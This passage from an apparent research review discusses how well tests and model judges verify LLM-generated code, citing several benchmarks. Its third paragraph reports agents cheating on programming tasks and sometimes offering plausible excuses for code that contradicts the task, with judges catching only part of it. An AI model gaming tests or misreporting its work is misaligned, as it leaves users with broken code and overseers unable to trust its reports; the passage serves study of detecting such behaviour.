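More rounds don't help when the visible tests miss the fault. In one setting in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), all 55 programs passed the visible tests at the start, so the loop revised none of them. Five then failed the hidden tests.

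An agent's own tests are a poor substitute for independent ones. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents that added features to software in stages, and 73.8% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the previous stage had failed, the figure was only 24.5%. Writing more tests may not help. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests based on a false premise about the task, and extra tests from the same model hardly improved the choice among 64 programs.

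Inspecting the code can show how a program passed its tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy. A model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection little. The judges in ImpossibleBench caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks, where agents sometimes gave plausible excuses for code that contradicted the task.

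The closest equivalent of a private test for writing is a human reader who has not seen the earlier drafts, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The loops that revised research ideas and conference abstracts had no such check. In the word-count tasks, a text could get a perfect score by meeting the stated requirements, whether or not it was worth reading.
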